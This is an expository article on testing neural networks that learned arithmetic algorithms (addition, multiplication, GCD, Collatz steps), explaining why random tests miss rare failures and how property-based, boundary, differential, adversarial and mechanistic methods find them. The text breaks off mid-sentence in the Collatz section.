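# Finding the inputs on which a neural network's learned algorithm fails: software testing, adversarial search and mechanistic prediction

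## Why random tests miss rare failures, and what the other methods do

A neural network can learn a procedure such as addition or sorting from worked examples. It often learns an approximation that matches the real procedure on almost every random input but gives wrong answers on a few inputs with a particular structure. Methods for finding those inputs come from software testing, automated search for inputs that make a given network fail, and the study of the network's internal computations.

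Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a small network to sort four whole numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999, in ascending order. Early in training, the network already sorted such lists perfectly. They then tested it on lists whose four numbers had one, two, three and four digits, such as 15, 4, 5303, 920, and its accuracy stayed below 10%. The first test missed this failure because uniform sampling rarely produces such lists. Nine in ten of the numbers up to 9,999 have four digits, and only one in a thousand has a single digit. The probability that a list has one number of each length is 24 × 0.001 × 0.009 × 0.09 × 0.9, or about one in 57,000. The network's accuracy at ordering the last digit also stalled at around 70% on lists of four-digit numbers that shared their first three digits. Uniform sampling produces about one such list in a billion.

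No error message accompanies such mistakes. A wrong answer that is well formed and comes without any warning is a silent failure.

Let A be the intended algorithm, the exact procedure that the network's makers wanted it to learn, and let f be the learned algorithm, the procedure that the trained network carries out. The failure set F contains every input x for which f(x) ≠ A(x). A generator is the program that draws test inputs, and the failure rate p is the probability that an input from a given generator lands in F. The sorting network's failure rate depends on the generator, even though its failure set stays the same. The rate is close to zero under the uniform generator and above 90% under a generator that always draws four different lengths.

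The sorting network is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (here single digits and commas), converts each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a small feed-forward network. For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much weight to give the other positions it can read, and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. Only attention heads move information between positions (Quirke and Barez, 2023, *Understanding Addition in Transformers*). The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer scores every possible next token, and it writes its answer one token at a time. The sorting network has six layers with six heads each and about 10.6 million weights,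 the numbers that training adjusts. Training starts from random weights set by a seed, so different seeds give different networks.

### An adder with a rare fault

Suppose a network adds two six-digit numbers and has learned to compute each digit of the answer from its own column and the four columns to the right. This works nearly always, because carries rarely travel far. A carry starts in a column whose digits sum to 10 or more, and it passes through a column on its left only if the digits there sum to exactly 9. If a carry passes through four such columns in a row, the network computes the next digit without using the column where the carry started, so it leaves the carry out. For 212345 + 187655, it returns 300000 instead of 400000.

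We can calculate the failure rate of this invented adder. Two random digits sum to 10 or more with probability 0.45 and to 9 with probability 0.1. The carry can start in the units column or the tens column, so the failure rate is 2 × 0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009. The adder gets 90 million of the trillion possible sums wrong.

An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, and in much of software testing it is the hard part. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes it as a bottleneck for automation, since without an automatic oracle a person has to decide whether the observed behaviour is right. For arithmetic, an ordinary program that adds exactly is a full oracle, so the difficulty lies in choosing the inputs. A tester who can check a million sums a second gets through all 10 billion pairs of five-digit numbers in under three hours and all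 pairs of six-digit numbers in about twelve days, but all pairs of ten-digit numbers would take about three million years.

### What a clean random test establishes

If a tester draws N inputs independently from a generator, an adder with failure rate p passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

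Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations on more than 30 patients. A University of York note on the same problem uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, as is conventional for two-sided intervals, which raises the 3 to about 3.7.

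With N = 10,000 the bound is 0.0003, so 10,000 random tests without a failure count against any failure rate above roughly one in 3,300 but are compatible with smaller ones. The six-digit adder fails at a rate of 0.00009 and passes 10,000 random tests about 41% of the time. For the sorting network, a tester would need about 171,000 uniform draws for a 95% chance of seeing even one list with four different lengths. Many of the transformers in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) are more than 99.999% accurate, and a tester needs at least 300,000 random tests without a failure to support that figure.

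The bound also holds only for inputs from the generator that produced the tests. Suppose someone uses the six-digit adder to check whether two amounts add up to 400,000. Unless both amounts end in zero, the units digits sum to 10 and the next four columns each sum to 9, so the adder fails on about nine such pairs in ten. Its failure rate on uniform inputs is still 0.00009. More random tests of the same kind would tighten the bound, but it would still cover only uniform inputs. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found the same problem in a network that was right on more than 99% of random additions but failed on long carries. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, draw a similar conclusion from earlier work on vision, medical imaging and language, where models with equally strong scores on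 held-out data often behaved very differently in real use.

### Properties and metamorphic relations

Property-based testing goes back to QuickCheck (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes a property, which is a rule that should hold for every input, as a function that returns true or false. The tester then writes an input generator or uses a ready-made one. QuickCheck evaluates the property on 100 random inputs and prints a counterexample if it finds one.

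Random counterexamples tend to be cluttered, so modern tools shrink them by trying smaller variants of the failing input and keeping those that still fail. Claessen and Hughes mention shrinking as an extension to the original tool by a user, Andy Gill. Well-Typed (2019), a Haskell consultancy, illustrates it with the false property that x + y is always zero, where a counterexample such as (28, 89) shrinks to (0, 1). For the six-digit adder, 212345 + 187655 might shrink to 1 + 99999, where the long carry is much easier to spot.

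A property can be true of the intended algorithm and still be too weak to expose a fault. The obvious property of addition is a + b = b + a. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change any column sum, so the six-digit adder returns the same wrong answer, 300000, for 212345 + 187655 and 187655 + 212345. It satisfies the property on all trillion pairs, so no generator can produce a counterexample. It also satisfies a + 0 = a, because adding zero never starts a carry. The QuickCheck paper includes an example of a half adder, a circuit that adds two bits and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. It passed 100 tests of commutativity, and a theorem prover confirmed the property for all inputs. A half adder whose carry output was stuck at 0 would have passed both checks.

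Two stronger properties, a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1, together determine addition completely, by induction on b. The adder breaks the second rule when it correctly returns 399999 for 212345 + 187654 but returns 300000 for 212345 + 187655. For 212345 + 187656 it returns 300001. The last two answers are both too low by 100,000, but they differ by 1, so the rule holds between them. Even this property therefore exposes the fault on fewer inputs than a full oracle does, and the generator still has to produce one of those inputs.

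Claessen and Hughes ran into that last problem with a unifier, a program that looks for a substitution that makes two symbolic expressions identical. All its properties passed, but when they looked at the test cases, they found that in over 95% of those that counted, one of the expressions was a bare variable, which makes the task trivial. A purpose-built generator reduced that share to 20–25%. A pass therefore shows that the stated property probably holds on most inputs of the kind the generator draws.

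Both a + b = b + a and the rule about b + 1 are metamorphic relations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a function over two or more inputs and their outputs. The tester compares the outputs with each other, without needing to know the correct one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the technique for programs whose answers are hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest path through a large road network. If the program returns different distances from x to y and from y to x on an undirected map, at least one distance is wrong.

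Their other idea was to build new tests from tests that had passed. One of their examples is a binary search with a bug that makes it skip an element. It finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, but fails to find the two neighbours, 18 and 40. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM*, note that metamorphic testing also works where an oracle exists. For plain arithmetic, it adds little to judging answers, because checking them against exact addition catches every error that a relation catches and more. It can still help in choosing which inputs to test next.

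### Testing by class and at boundaries

Partition testing divides the inputs into classes and tests each class. Zhou and colleagues explain that the tester hopes each class is homogeneous, meaning that the program gets either all of its members right or all of them wrong, so a few tests can stand for the rest. The division usually comes from the specification or the program's code. For an adder, a natural choice is to divide inputs by the length of the longest carry run, which is the number of neighbouring columns that a carry passes through. A thousand tests for each length would reveal the six-digit adder's failures, because it fails on every input with a run of four or more.

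The chance of finding a rare failure depends heavily on how the tester divides the tests among the classes. Zhou and colleagues discuss proportional sampling, in which each class gets tests in proportion to its size. Earlier work had proved that this is never worse than random testing at detecting a fault, whatever the classes, but it is hardly better when the fault is in a tiny class. Out of 10,000 tests, a class that makes up one input in 57,000 would get less than a fifth of a test. To find rare failures, the tester should instead give every class a fixed number of tests, however small the class. Claessen and Hughes cite studies from the 1980s and later that found partition testing only slightly more effective than random testing, so that running 20% more random tests would remove the advantage. That may well be true of typical bugs in ordinary programs, but for the sorting network, a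 handful of lists with four different lengths could replace 171,000 random ones.

The results depend on how the tester chooses the classes, and a pass is little evidence about distinctions the tester did not think of. If someone had sorted the adder's inputs by the size of the first number, each class would have contained a few failures and none would have stood out.

Boundary-value testing picks inputs at and just beside the points where the intended algorithm changes its behaviour or reaches a limit. For addition, these include columns that sum to 9 or 10, sums that gain a digit, and the smallest and largest numbers allowed. The tester needs a specification to identify the boundaries. Zhao and colleagues tried tests of both kinds on transformers that added two, three or four numbers from 0 to 999. All the transformers were more than 97% accurate on random sums. The two-number adder scored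 99.99% on pairs in which every column produced a carry, but 98.03% on sums within 2 of a multiple of 1,000.

The gap probably comes from how far carries have to travel. When most columns reach 10 by themselves, the adder can work out each carry from nearby digits. A total of exactly 1,000 usually requires a carry from the units to pass through two columns of 9. A tester who assumed that only sums with many carries were hard would have missed this weakness. With four numbers, the scores fell to about 95% on both sets. These drops are modest compared with the sorting network's collapse.

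### Comparison, search and prediction from the inside

Differential testing feeds the same input to two or more comparable systems and finds inputs on which their outputs differ. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, used it on C compilers because working out the correct result for each random program by hand was impractical. The tests showed that one compiler rejected the number 0x000001 if it had too many leading zeros. Compilers can also produce different results without either being wrong, because the C standard leaves some results open.

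Addition has one right answer, so if two adders disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A tester could train two adders from different seeds and run both on millions of inputs, consulting an oracle only when they differ. If the second adder used one more column than the first, most of the first adder's failures would show up as disagreements. But if both used the same five columns, they would agree on every wrong answer. Two adders can therefore pass the test without being correct, and networks that learn from the same data may well share faults. The comparison also doesn't help the tester choose inputs, so a random generator will miss rare disagreements just as it misses rare errors.

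Adversarial search uses the network's own outputs to decide what to try next. The tester picks a measure of how close the network is to failing and searches for inputs that bring it closer. For an adder, this could be the gap between the scores of the correct next digit and the highest-scoring wrong digit. The search changes a digit or two, keeps the changes that narrow the gap, and repeats. If the tester has access to the weights, the search can also compute gradients, which estimate how a small change in each input value would affect the gap. Digits do not change by small amounts, so for arithmetic the gradient is only a rough guide to which digit to replace.

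Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, describe a search that uses no gradients. It draws random inputs from a region, keeps the best ones, shrinks the region around them, and draws again. They ran it on 45 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark with 10 safety properties. It found a violation in every case that exhaustive verification tools had reported as unsafe, often much faster than they had.

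Any counterexample that such a search finds is a real failure. Finding none does not guarantee that none exist, as Das and Mohalik say of their own search. It does not even support the 3/N bound, because the search's inputs are not independent draws from a fixed generator. The search can also fail if the model's scores do not change as inputs get closer to a failure. If the six-digit adder gave equally confident scores for carries that crossed no columns and carries that crossed three, the search would have nothing to guide it towards carries that crossed four.

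Mechanistic prediction starts from the weights, or from activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input. The analyst works out how the network gets its answers and deduces which inputs it must get wrong. An analyst who has established that each digit of the six-digit adder's answer depends on five columns can deduce all 90 million failures without running any tests. Quirke and Barez did this with a real transformer that had trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. Their analysis predicted that the network would handle a rare kind of sum badly, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

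The method needs full access to the network and a lot of skilled work, but it is the only one of these methods that can rule out failures across an entire class of untested inputs, provided that the explanation is complete. Explanations of trained networks usually have gaps. Quirke and Barez, for example, had not worked out in detail how their network computes the leading digits of its answers. Predictions from a partial explanation are hypotheses until someone runs the network on the inputs they identify.

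## A network that multiplied 100-digit numbers but failed on long carries and leading zeros

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced a network that learned to add and multiply binary numbers from examples of at most 20 bits. The network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. A year later, Price and colleagues trained larger versions on decimal arithmetic. Their best multiplier got more than 99% of random 100-digit products completely right but could not multiply 2 by 2 if both numbers had 99 zeros in front.

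The Neural GPU keeps a grid of cells, four cells wide and as long as the input. In the original version, each cell holds 24 numbers. The network writes the input symbols into the first column, one per cell, and then repeatedly updates all the cells at once. Each update computes a cell's new values from its old ones and those of nearby cells, using the same weights everywhere. For an input of n symbols, the network runs n rounds of updates and reads the answer off the first column. The same 30,000 or so weights can therefore be used for numbers of any length. Two d-digit numbers and a plus sign take up 2d + 1 symbols, so the network runs more rounds than the sum has digits, and a carry has time to cross the whole sum. If a trained network loses long carries, the cause is probably what it learned and not a lack of computing steps.

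Training was unreliable. Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks for each task, with different settings and seeds, and usually only a few generalized to 2,000 bits. Price and colleagues ran about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks and counted a run as a success if the network got every digit right on more than 99% of longer random inputs. About 41% of runs succeeded at the original size and 53% with 128 numbers per cell. Decimal multiplication also required training in stages, first in base 2, then base 4, then base 10.

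### How often a random sum contains a long carry

As in the six-digit adder, a decimal column passes on an incoming carry only if its digits sum to 9, which has probability 1/10. The columns of a random sum are independent, so k neighbouring columns all pass on a carry with probability 10^−k. In binary, a column passes on a carry only if its two bits differ, which has probability 1/2, so the probability for k neighbouring columns is 2^−k.

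The length k here counts only the columns that pass the carry on. Izsak and Pippenger (2008), in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants*, also count the column where the carry starts, so their run of seven is a run of six here. In decimal, this choice changes the probability of a given run length by a factor of ten.

A run also needs a column that starts the carry. In base b, this happens with probability 1/2 − 1/(2b), a formula that appears in *On adding a list of numbers (and other one-dependent determinantal processes)* (2009). It gives 0.45 for decimal and 0.25 for binary. A run of k can start in any of the n − k rightmost columns of an n-digit sum, so the expected number of runs of at least k columns is

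(n − k) × 0.45 × 10^−k

For 100-digit numbers and a run of seven, this comes to 93 × 0.45 × 10^−7, or about one run in 240,000 sums. A test with 10,000 random sums has a 4% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would take about 720,000 sums. Each extra column makes the run roughly ten times rarer. Someone who knows how addition works can test for the failure with a single input, such as 99,999,999 + 1, where the carry starts in the units column and passes through seven columns of 9.

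A pass mark of 99% would hide the failure even if the tester met a sum with a long carry by chance. A 100-digit adder that failed on every sum with a carry run of seven or more, and on no others, would score 99.9996% on random sums.

Using longer random inputs barely lengthens the carry chains. Pippenger (2002) proved in *Analysis of Carry Propagation in Addition* that the longest carry chain in a random n-bit sum averages log₂ n plus a bounded term. Going from 20 bits to 2,000 bits therefore adds only about seven columns to the longest chain. In the 2,000-bit additions that Kaiser and Sutskever's network got right, the longest chain would typically have been around 11 bits. By the binary version of the formula above, a run of 30 would occur in only one such sum in two million.

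Decimal carry chains are even shorter. In random 50-digit sums, chains of up to four columns account for 99.8% of the probability, according to *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024). The formula gives the same figure if the four columns include the one where the carry starts.

### Where the decimal adders broke

To measure how far carries could travel, Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network began to get more than half of the sums wrong. For 94% of the seeds, this happened at 7 to 9 digits. Another 5.5%, or about 60 networks, lasted until at least 33 digits, and the best one until 112. Kaiser and Price's *neural-gpu* code page lists the settings for these decimal carry tests as 128 numbers per cell and up to 100,000 training steps.

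The networks usually start to fail near the carry length at which their training data would have run out of examples. A run of seven occurs in about one in 1.7 million random 20-digit sums and a run of nine in about one in 200 million, so the training data gave most of these networks little reason to learn longer carries. The 60 or so exceptions are harder to explain, because they handled carries longer than any number in their training data. A test on random sums would hardly have distinguished them from the other networks.

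The 50% threshold is also lenient, because a network that got a third of all 20-digit carries wrong would still count as working at that length. These figures are therefore upper limits on the carry lengths that the adders can handle reliably.

An obvious repair is to add the rare cases to the training data. When Price and colleagues occasionally included 20-digit sums with long carries, the network learned to carry across 20 digits but still failed at 30. The extra examples let it handle longer carries but did not teach it the general rule. A tester who checked only carries as long as those in the new training data would have thought the problem was solved.

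A similar repair worked better in transformers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes adders that handled random sums longer than those in training but failed on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry. The researchers then changed the training generator to pick a carry length uniformly and then draw a random sum containing such a carry. Adders trained on these sums could handle long carries in sums longer than those in training. The 30-digit limit therefore seems to reflect how the Neural GPU learns, since better coverage of carries can produce a more general rule in another kind of network.

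A later study of addition tested too few long carry runs to reveal a failure on them. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sums of up to 40 digits, and the best of ten training runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Errors were about as common with carries as without, so they concluded that carries were not a major obstacle. They tested 1,000 random sums at each length. At 100 digits, that many sums contain about four carry runs of four or more columns and probably none of six.

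Their conclusion may still be right for the format they used. The network writes the units digit first, so each new digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the column before. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a test that could settle the question for one set of adders. It used at least 500 sums for every maximum carry length up to 20. The adders that wrote the units digit first stayed close to perfect at every length, while those that wrote the leading digit first fell to 80% accuracy on the longest carries.

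Some current tests combine random inputs with chosen edge cases. Papailiopoulos runs a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. The checking program tries 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, including boundary values and the longest possible carries. The pass mark is 99% on the random pairs. If the program counted all 10,010 sums together, an adder could fail every edge case and still score 99.9%, so the edge-case results are useful only if someone looks at them separately.

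In *MicroAdder*, one entrant, evindor, calls long carry chains such as 9999999999 + 1 the hardest test case. Evindor made 80% of the sums carry-heavy at the start of training. The resulting network has 57 weights and got all 10,010 sums right.

### Leading zeros

The decimal multiplier also often failed on numbers with leading zeros, a weakness that had little to do with carries. When Price and colleagues tested the 100 pairs of single-digit numbers with many zeros added in front of each number, one trained network got 38 of them wrong. Without the zeros, the same network had correctly multiplied every single-digit pair they list.

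With 99 zeros in front of each number, the network's wrong answers to 2 × 1, 2 × 2, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 ended in 07, 14, 21 and 28, as if the 2 were a 7. They also contained a block of stray digits much further to the left. The network still multiplied 3 by 3 and 3 by 5 correctly in the same format. Nothing in the output marked the wrong answers as unreliable.

No realistic number of random tests would find this failure. If all 100 digits of both numbers are random, the chance that each number starts with 99 zeros is 10^−198. A boundary-value test finds it immediately, because single-digit numbers padded to the full 100 digits are an obvious limit to try, and there are only 100 pairs of them. Leading zeros also don't change a number's value, so the network should give the same answer with and without them. Testing this metamorphic relation leads to the failing inputs too.

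A much larger network failed in a closely related way. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) describes a language model with 220 million weights, trained on random additions in which about 90% of the numbers had 60 digits. It got 100% of new random additions right, but only 1.4% of a test set with a balanced mix of lengths. When the researchers trained the model on balanced lengths instead, it scored 100% on both sets. The original model failed because the numbers were short, whereas the Neural GPU could handle short numbers but failed when zeros made them long. A generator that draws digits uniformly almost never produces either kind of input.

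### What a comparison between seeds would find

Multipliers from different seeds failed on different zero-padded pairs, whereas the networks consistently failed on long carries. This difference matters for differential testing.

Suppose two multipliers each fail on 38 of the 100 padded pairs, independently of each other. On about 47 pairs, one network will be right and the other wrong, so their answers will differ. On about 14 more, both will be wrong, and they may well give different wrong answers. The tester would notice the problem by comparing the answers, without knowing any correct products, but would still have to think of trying padded numbers.

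Comparing two adders' answers is much less dependable for long carries. If a tester picks two of the 1,121 adders at random, there is an 88% chance that both break at 7 to 9 digits, and both will usually be wrong on a carry of 20 digits. When both are wrong, the comparison detects the failure only if they happen to drop the carry at different columns, because otherwise they return the same wrong answer. The tester would need to train about 49 adders to have a 95% chance of including at least one that carries further than nine digits, and a majority vote would then favor the adders that were wrong.

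Kaiser and Sutskever found that averaging the outputs of five networks almost always gave perfect generalization on binary tasks. Price and colleagues inferred that averaging would remove the leading-zero errors, because these vary from seed to seed, but noted that the failures on long carries are consistent.

The reason is easiest to see if we write the output of a network with seed s on input x as

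f_s(x) = μ(x) + ε_s(x)

where μ(x) is the average output over all seeds and ε_s(x) is the deviation of this particular network. If we average M networks with independent seeds, the variance of the deviation shrinks to 1/M of its original size, while μ(x) stays the same. If μ(x) points to the correct digit, a large enough ensemble will give that digit almost every time. If nearly all seeds lose the carry, μ(x) points to the wrong digit, and a larger ensemble makes the wrong answer more certain.

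*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that averaging the outputs of many networks can produce exact binary addition under certain conditions. The proof concerns two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, where the outputs for a given input follow a bell curve across seeds, with a centre determined by the training data. Each training example shows one local rule, such as how to add two bits or pass a carry to the next position, and 40 examples are enough for 10-bit numbers. With such data, the centre of the curve indicates the correct bit at every step, so averaging enough networks and rounding after each step gives the correct sum with high probability. The networks apply these local rules repeatedly, so a long carry needs no rule of its own. There is no such guarantee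 for networks trained on random sums of up to 20 digits, and the results for the 1,121 adders suggest that their average would be wrong on long carries.

### Whether more seeds would solve the problem

One could train many networks and keep the best instead of averaging them. This makes sense if a few seeds give much better networks than the rest. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this pattern in small transformers, which they trained from hundreds of seeds on sums of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit sums. At many network sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one low and one high, and larger networks were more likely to land in the high one. The decimal Neural GPUs show a similar gap between the 94% that failed by nine digits and the 5.5% that reached at least 33.

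In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) redesigned the network so that all five of their training runs got close to 100% of the bits right in products of random 200-bit numbers. On 2,000-bit numbers, the best of the five made errors in only 19 of 1,024 products, and Freivalds and Liepins suggested that more training runs might produce a network that generalized perfectly. But most of their networks also made a few mistakes on short inputs, sometimes on examples from the training set. Because the test products were random, even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that a network could handle rare carries or padded zeros.

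To pick the best adder, a tester needs a test that separates good seeds from bad ones, which for carries means constructed sums. With such a test, about 53 training runs would give a 95% chance of finding an adder that lasts until at least 33 digits. Getting much further by luck alone would take a lot of computing time. The best of 1,121 runs was wrong more than half the time at 112 digits, and Price and colleagues' extrapolation extends to 200 million trials. Even at five minutes per run, roughly what evindor reports for the 57-weight adder, one machine would need about 1,900 years to complete that many. Each promising network would then need tests with still longer carries, and passing them would show only that it worked up to the longest carry tried.

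## Greatest common divisors and Collatz steps: errors that follow an exact rule

A tester who knows that an adder fails on long carries can predict which inputs it will get wrong, but not what it will output. In two studies of small transformers, researchers found rules that predict both for most of the errors. They found these rules by sorting test inputs into classes and comparing the outputs in each class with the correct answers, without needing to look at the weights.

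### A model with a list of divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. For example, the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to compute the GCD of pairs of numbers drawn uniformly from 1 to 1,000,000. Charton trained separate models for numbers written in different bases, ranging from 2 to 10,000.

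Each model was tested on two sets of 100,000 pairs each. The natural set contained uniformly drawn pairs. The stratified set had about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, made by picking a number k from 1 to 100, drawing two numbers with no common factor, and multiplying both by k. In base 10, the best model got 84.7% of the natural set right, but only 13 of the 100 GCDs in the stratified set.

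Charton then tabulated the model's most common answer for each GCD and found three rules:

1. The model gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same GCD, whether the answer is right or wrong.
2. It is right only if the GCD is on a list of products of the base's prime factors.
3. Otherwise, it answers with the largest number on the list that divides the GCD.

In base 10, the list up to 100 is 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. The model therefore answers 10 if the GCD is 30, 16 if it is 32, and 1 if it is 7. The manual for *Int2Int* (2025), a public code package for such experiments, uses the GCD as its first example and describes the same pattern, but gives only the rough form of the rule.

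The last few digits of a decimal number show whether it is divisible by a number on the list. One digit is enough for 2, 5 or 10, and four are enough for 16. Testing for 3 or 7 takes every digit. Charton concludes that the model compares the endings of the two numbers rather than using anything like Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller one. In base 31, which is prime, the model gets only the GCDs 1 and 31 right. In base 420, which has the prime factors 2, 3, 5 and 7, it gets 38 different GCDs right.

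The list of correct GCDs grows in jumps during training. In base 30, the model started with 17. It then learned 25 together with 50, 75 and 100, later 8 together with 24, 40 and 72, and finally 27 and 54. The three rules held throughout, but a tester would have to work out the list again for each new version of the model. In base 30, models with 300,000 and 714 million weights both scored about 93% on random pairs, so a larger network barely helps.

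### How one model can score both 84.7% and 13 out of 100

The probability that k divides two random numbers is 1/k². The probability that the two quotients then have no common factor is 6/π², or about 0.61, whatever k is. Therefore

P(GCD = k) = 6/(π²k²)

About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, 15% have a GCD of 2, and 0.0065% have a GCD of 97. The probabilities of the 13 GCDs on the list add up to 84.3%, close to the measured 84.7%. The other 87 GCDs up to 100 make up 15% of random pairs, and nearly half of those pairs have a GCD of 3.

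Charton's appendix gives a theoretical score of 88.6%, which does not fit, apparently because of a mistake in the formula for combining two primes. If the model handled every power of 2 and 5, its score would be 6/π² × 4/3 × 25/24, or 84.4%. For base 15, the same calculation gives 71.2%, close to the model's score of 71.7%, while the appendix predicts 80.3%.

Unlike the Neural GPU's failures on long carries, these failures are common, so a few dozen random pairs would be enough to find one. Random pairs are much less useful for working out the rule, because a natural test set of 100,000 pairs contains only about six with a GCD of 97, compared with about 1,000 in the stratified set.

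The two test sets can also rank models differently. Charton trained another base-10 model on many more small numbers, so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones. It scored 97.6% on random pairs and got 48 GCDs right. Adding more pairs with large GCDs raised the count to 65 but lowered the score on random pairs to 94.3%.

*Emergent properties with repeated examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) counts how many GCDs a model predicts correctly, testing each on 1,000 pairs, because accuracy on random pairs overstates how well such models do. Charton and Kempe trained base-1000 models on about a billion examples. Models that saw 25 million different examples about 42 times each got 62 GCDs right on average, compared with 27 for models that saw a new example every time.

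### What property-based tests would have found

Charton did not run property-based tests, but the rules are precise enough to work out what such tests would have shown. The following percentages are deduced from the rules for the base-10 model, not measured, and assume that all inputs stay within the range used in training.

| Property | Random pairs on which the model breaks it |
|---|---|
| The answer divides both inputs | none |
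| gcd(a, b) = gcd(a + b, b) | none |
| gcd(2a, 2b) = 2 gcd(a, b) | 0.4% |
| gcd(10a, 10b) = 10 gcd(a, b) | 0.55% |
| The two quotients are not both multiples of 3 | 11% |
| The two quotients share no factor | 16% |
| gcd(7a, 7b) = 7 gcd(a, b) | all |

The most obvious property to test is that the answer divides both inputs. The model's wrong answers all pass this test, because they are divisors of the correct answer. For 14 and 21, for example, the model answers 1 instead of 7, and 1 divides both numbers.

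A tester can catch every wrong answer by dividing both inputs by the answer and checking that the quotients share no factor. In the example, the quotients are 14 and 21, which share the factor 7. But a program that can check this for any pair can also compute the GCD, so the tester would already have a full oracle. A much simpler partial oracle checks whether both quotients are multiples of 3. It catches about 71% of the wrong answers, because no number on the list is a multiple of 3.

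The metamorphic relation gcd(ca, cb) = c gcd(a, b) can be a very strong test or an almost useless one, depending on c. Multiplying both inputs by 7 makes the correct answer seven times as large but leaves the model's answer unchanged, so the relation fails even for pairs that the model gets right. For example, the model correctly answers 2 for 4 and 6, but it also answers 2 for 28 and 42, where the correct answer is 14.

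If the tester doubles 14 and 21 instead, the model's answer goes from 1 to 2. Both answers are wrong, but the relation holds. Doubling reveals a fault only if 16 divides both original numbers, because 16 is the highest power of 2 in the list. Multiplying by 10, perhaps the most natural choice for decimal numbers, is hardly any better.

The model satisfies gcd(a, b) = gcd(a + b, b), the basis of Euclid's algorithm, because its answer depends only on the GCD, which is the same on both sides. It satisfies gcd(a, b) = gcd(b, a) for the same reason. These two relations and gcd(a, a) = a determine the GCD of any two numbers, so the model, which gets some GCDs wrong, must break gcd(a, a) = a for some numbers. By the rules, it should do so for 87 of the first 100. For example, it should answer 1 for 7 and 7. This prediction is less certain than the others because pairs of equal numbers hardly ever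 occurred in training or testing.

The success of differential testing would also depend on which models are compared. A second base-10 model with the same list would give the same wrong answers. A base-30 model has multiples of 3 on its list, so it would disagree with the base-10 model whenever the GCD is a multiple of 3. Training a model in another base is an easy way to get different faults on this task.

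### Balanced training data breaks the rules

Charton also trained models on data in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. One base-10 model scored 81% on random pairs at one point in training, 6% after another 300,000 examples, and 4% after 300,000 more. It got 14 or 15 GCDs right each time, but about half of them changed from one test to the next.

The model still sorted pairs by the largest number on its list that divided both inputs. One class contains all pairs whose GCD is divisible by neither 2 nor 5, as is true of 40 of the GCDs up to 100. In natural data, 84% of the pairs in this class have a GCD of 1, so 1 is the best guess. In balanced data, 1 is no more common than 3 or 97, so training does little to favor any one of them. The model's answer for the whole class was 1 at first, then split between 11 and 19, then became 73.

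These wrong answers are much easier to catch. If two numbers have a GCD of 1, then 73 cannot divide both, so checking that the answer divides both inputs now catches the error. Whether a property is strong enough to catch the errors depends on how the network fails, which a tester usually does not know in advance.

With balanced training in base 1000, the model eventually stopped following the rule that pairs with the same GCD get the same answer. At one stage, it gave 18 different answers to pairs with a GCD of 1. Later in training, it got 95 of the 100 GCDs right, but was correct on only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, 74% with a GCD of 2 and 85% with a GCD of 3. These figures imply a score of about 60% on random pairs. Testing only on the stratified set would badly overrate this model, just as testing only on random pairs would overrate the original one.

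### The two loops of a long Collatz step

A Collatz sequence starts from any positive whole number. If the number is even, the next one is half of it. If it is odd, the next one is (3n + 1)/2. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers to predict the result of many such steps at once. Their long Collatz step starts from an odd number and has two loops:

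- The climbing loop replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. The number of repetitions is k.
- The halving loop then divides by 2 until the result is odd. The number of repetitions is k′.

For example, 11 climbs to 17 and then 26, and one halving gives 13, so k = 2 and k′ = 1. Each pass through the climbing loop multiplies n + 1 by 3/2, so the final result is

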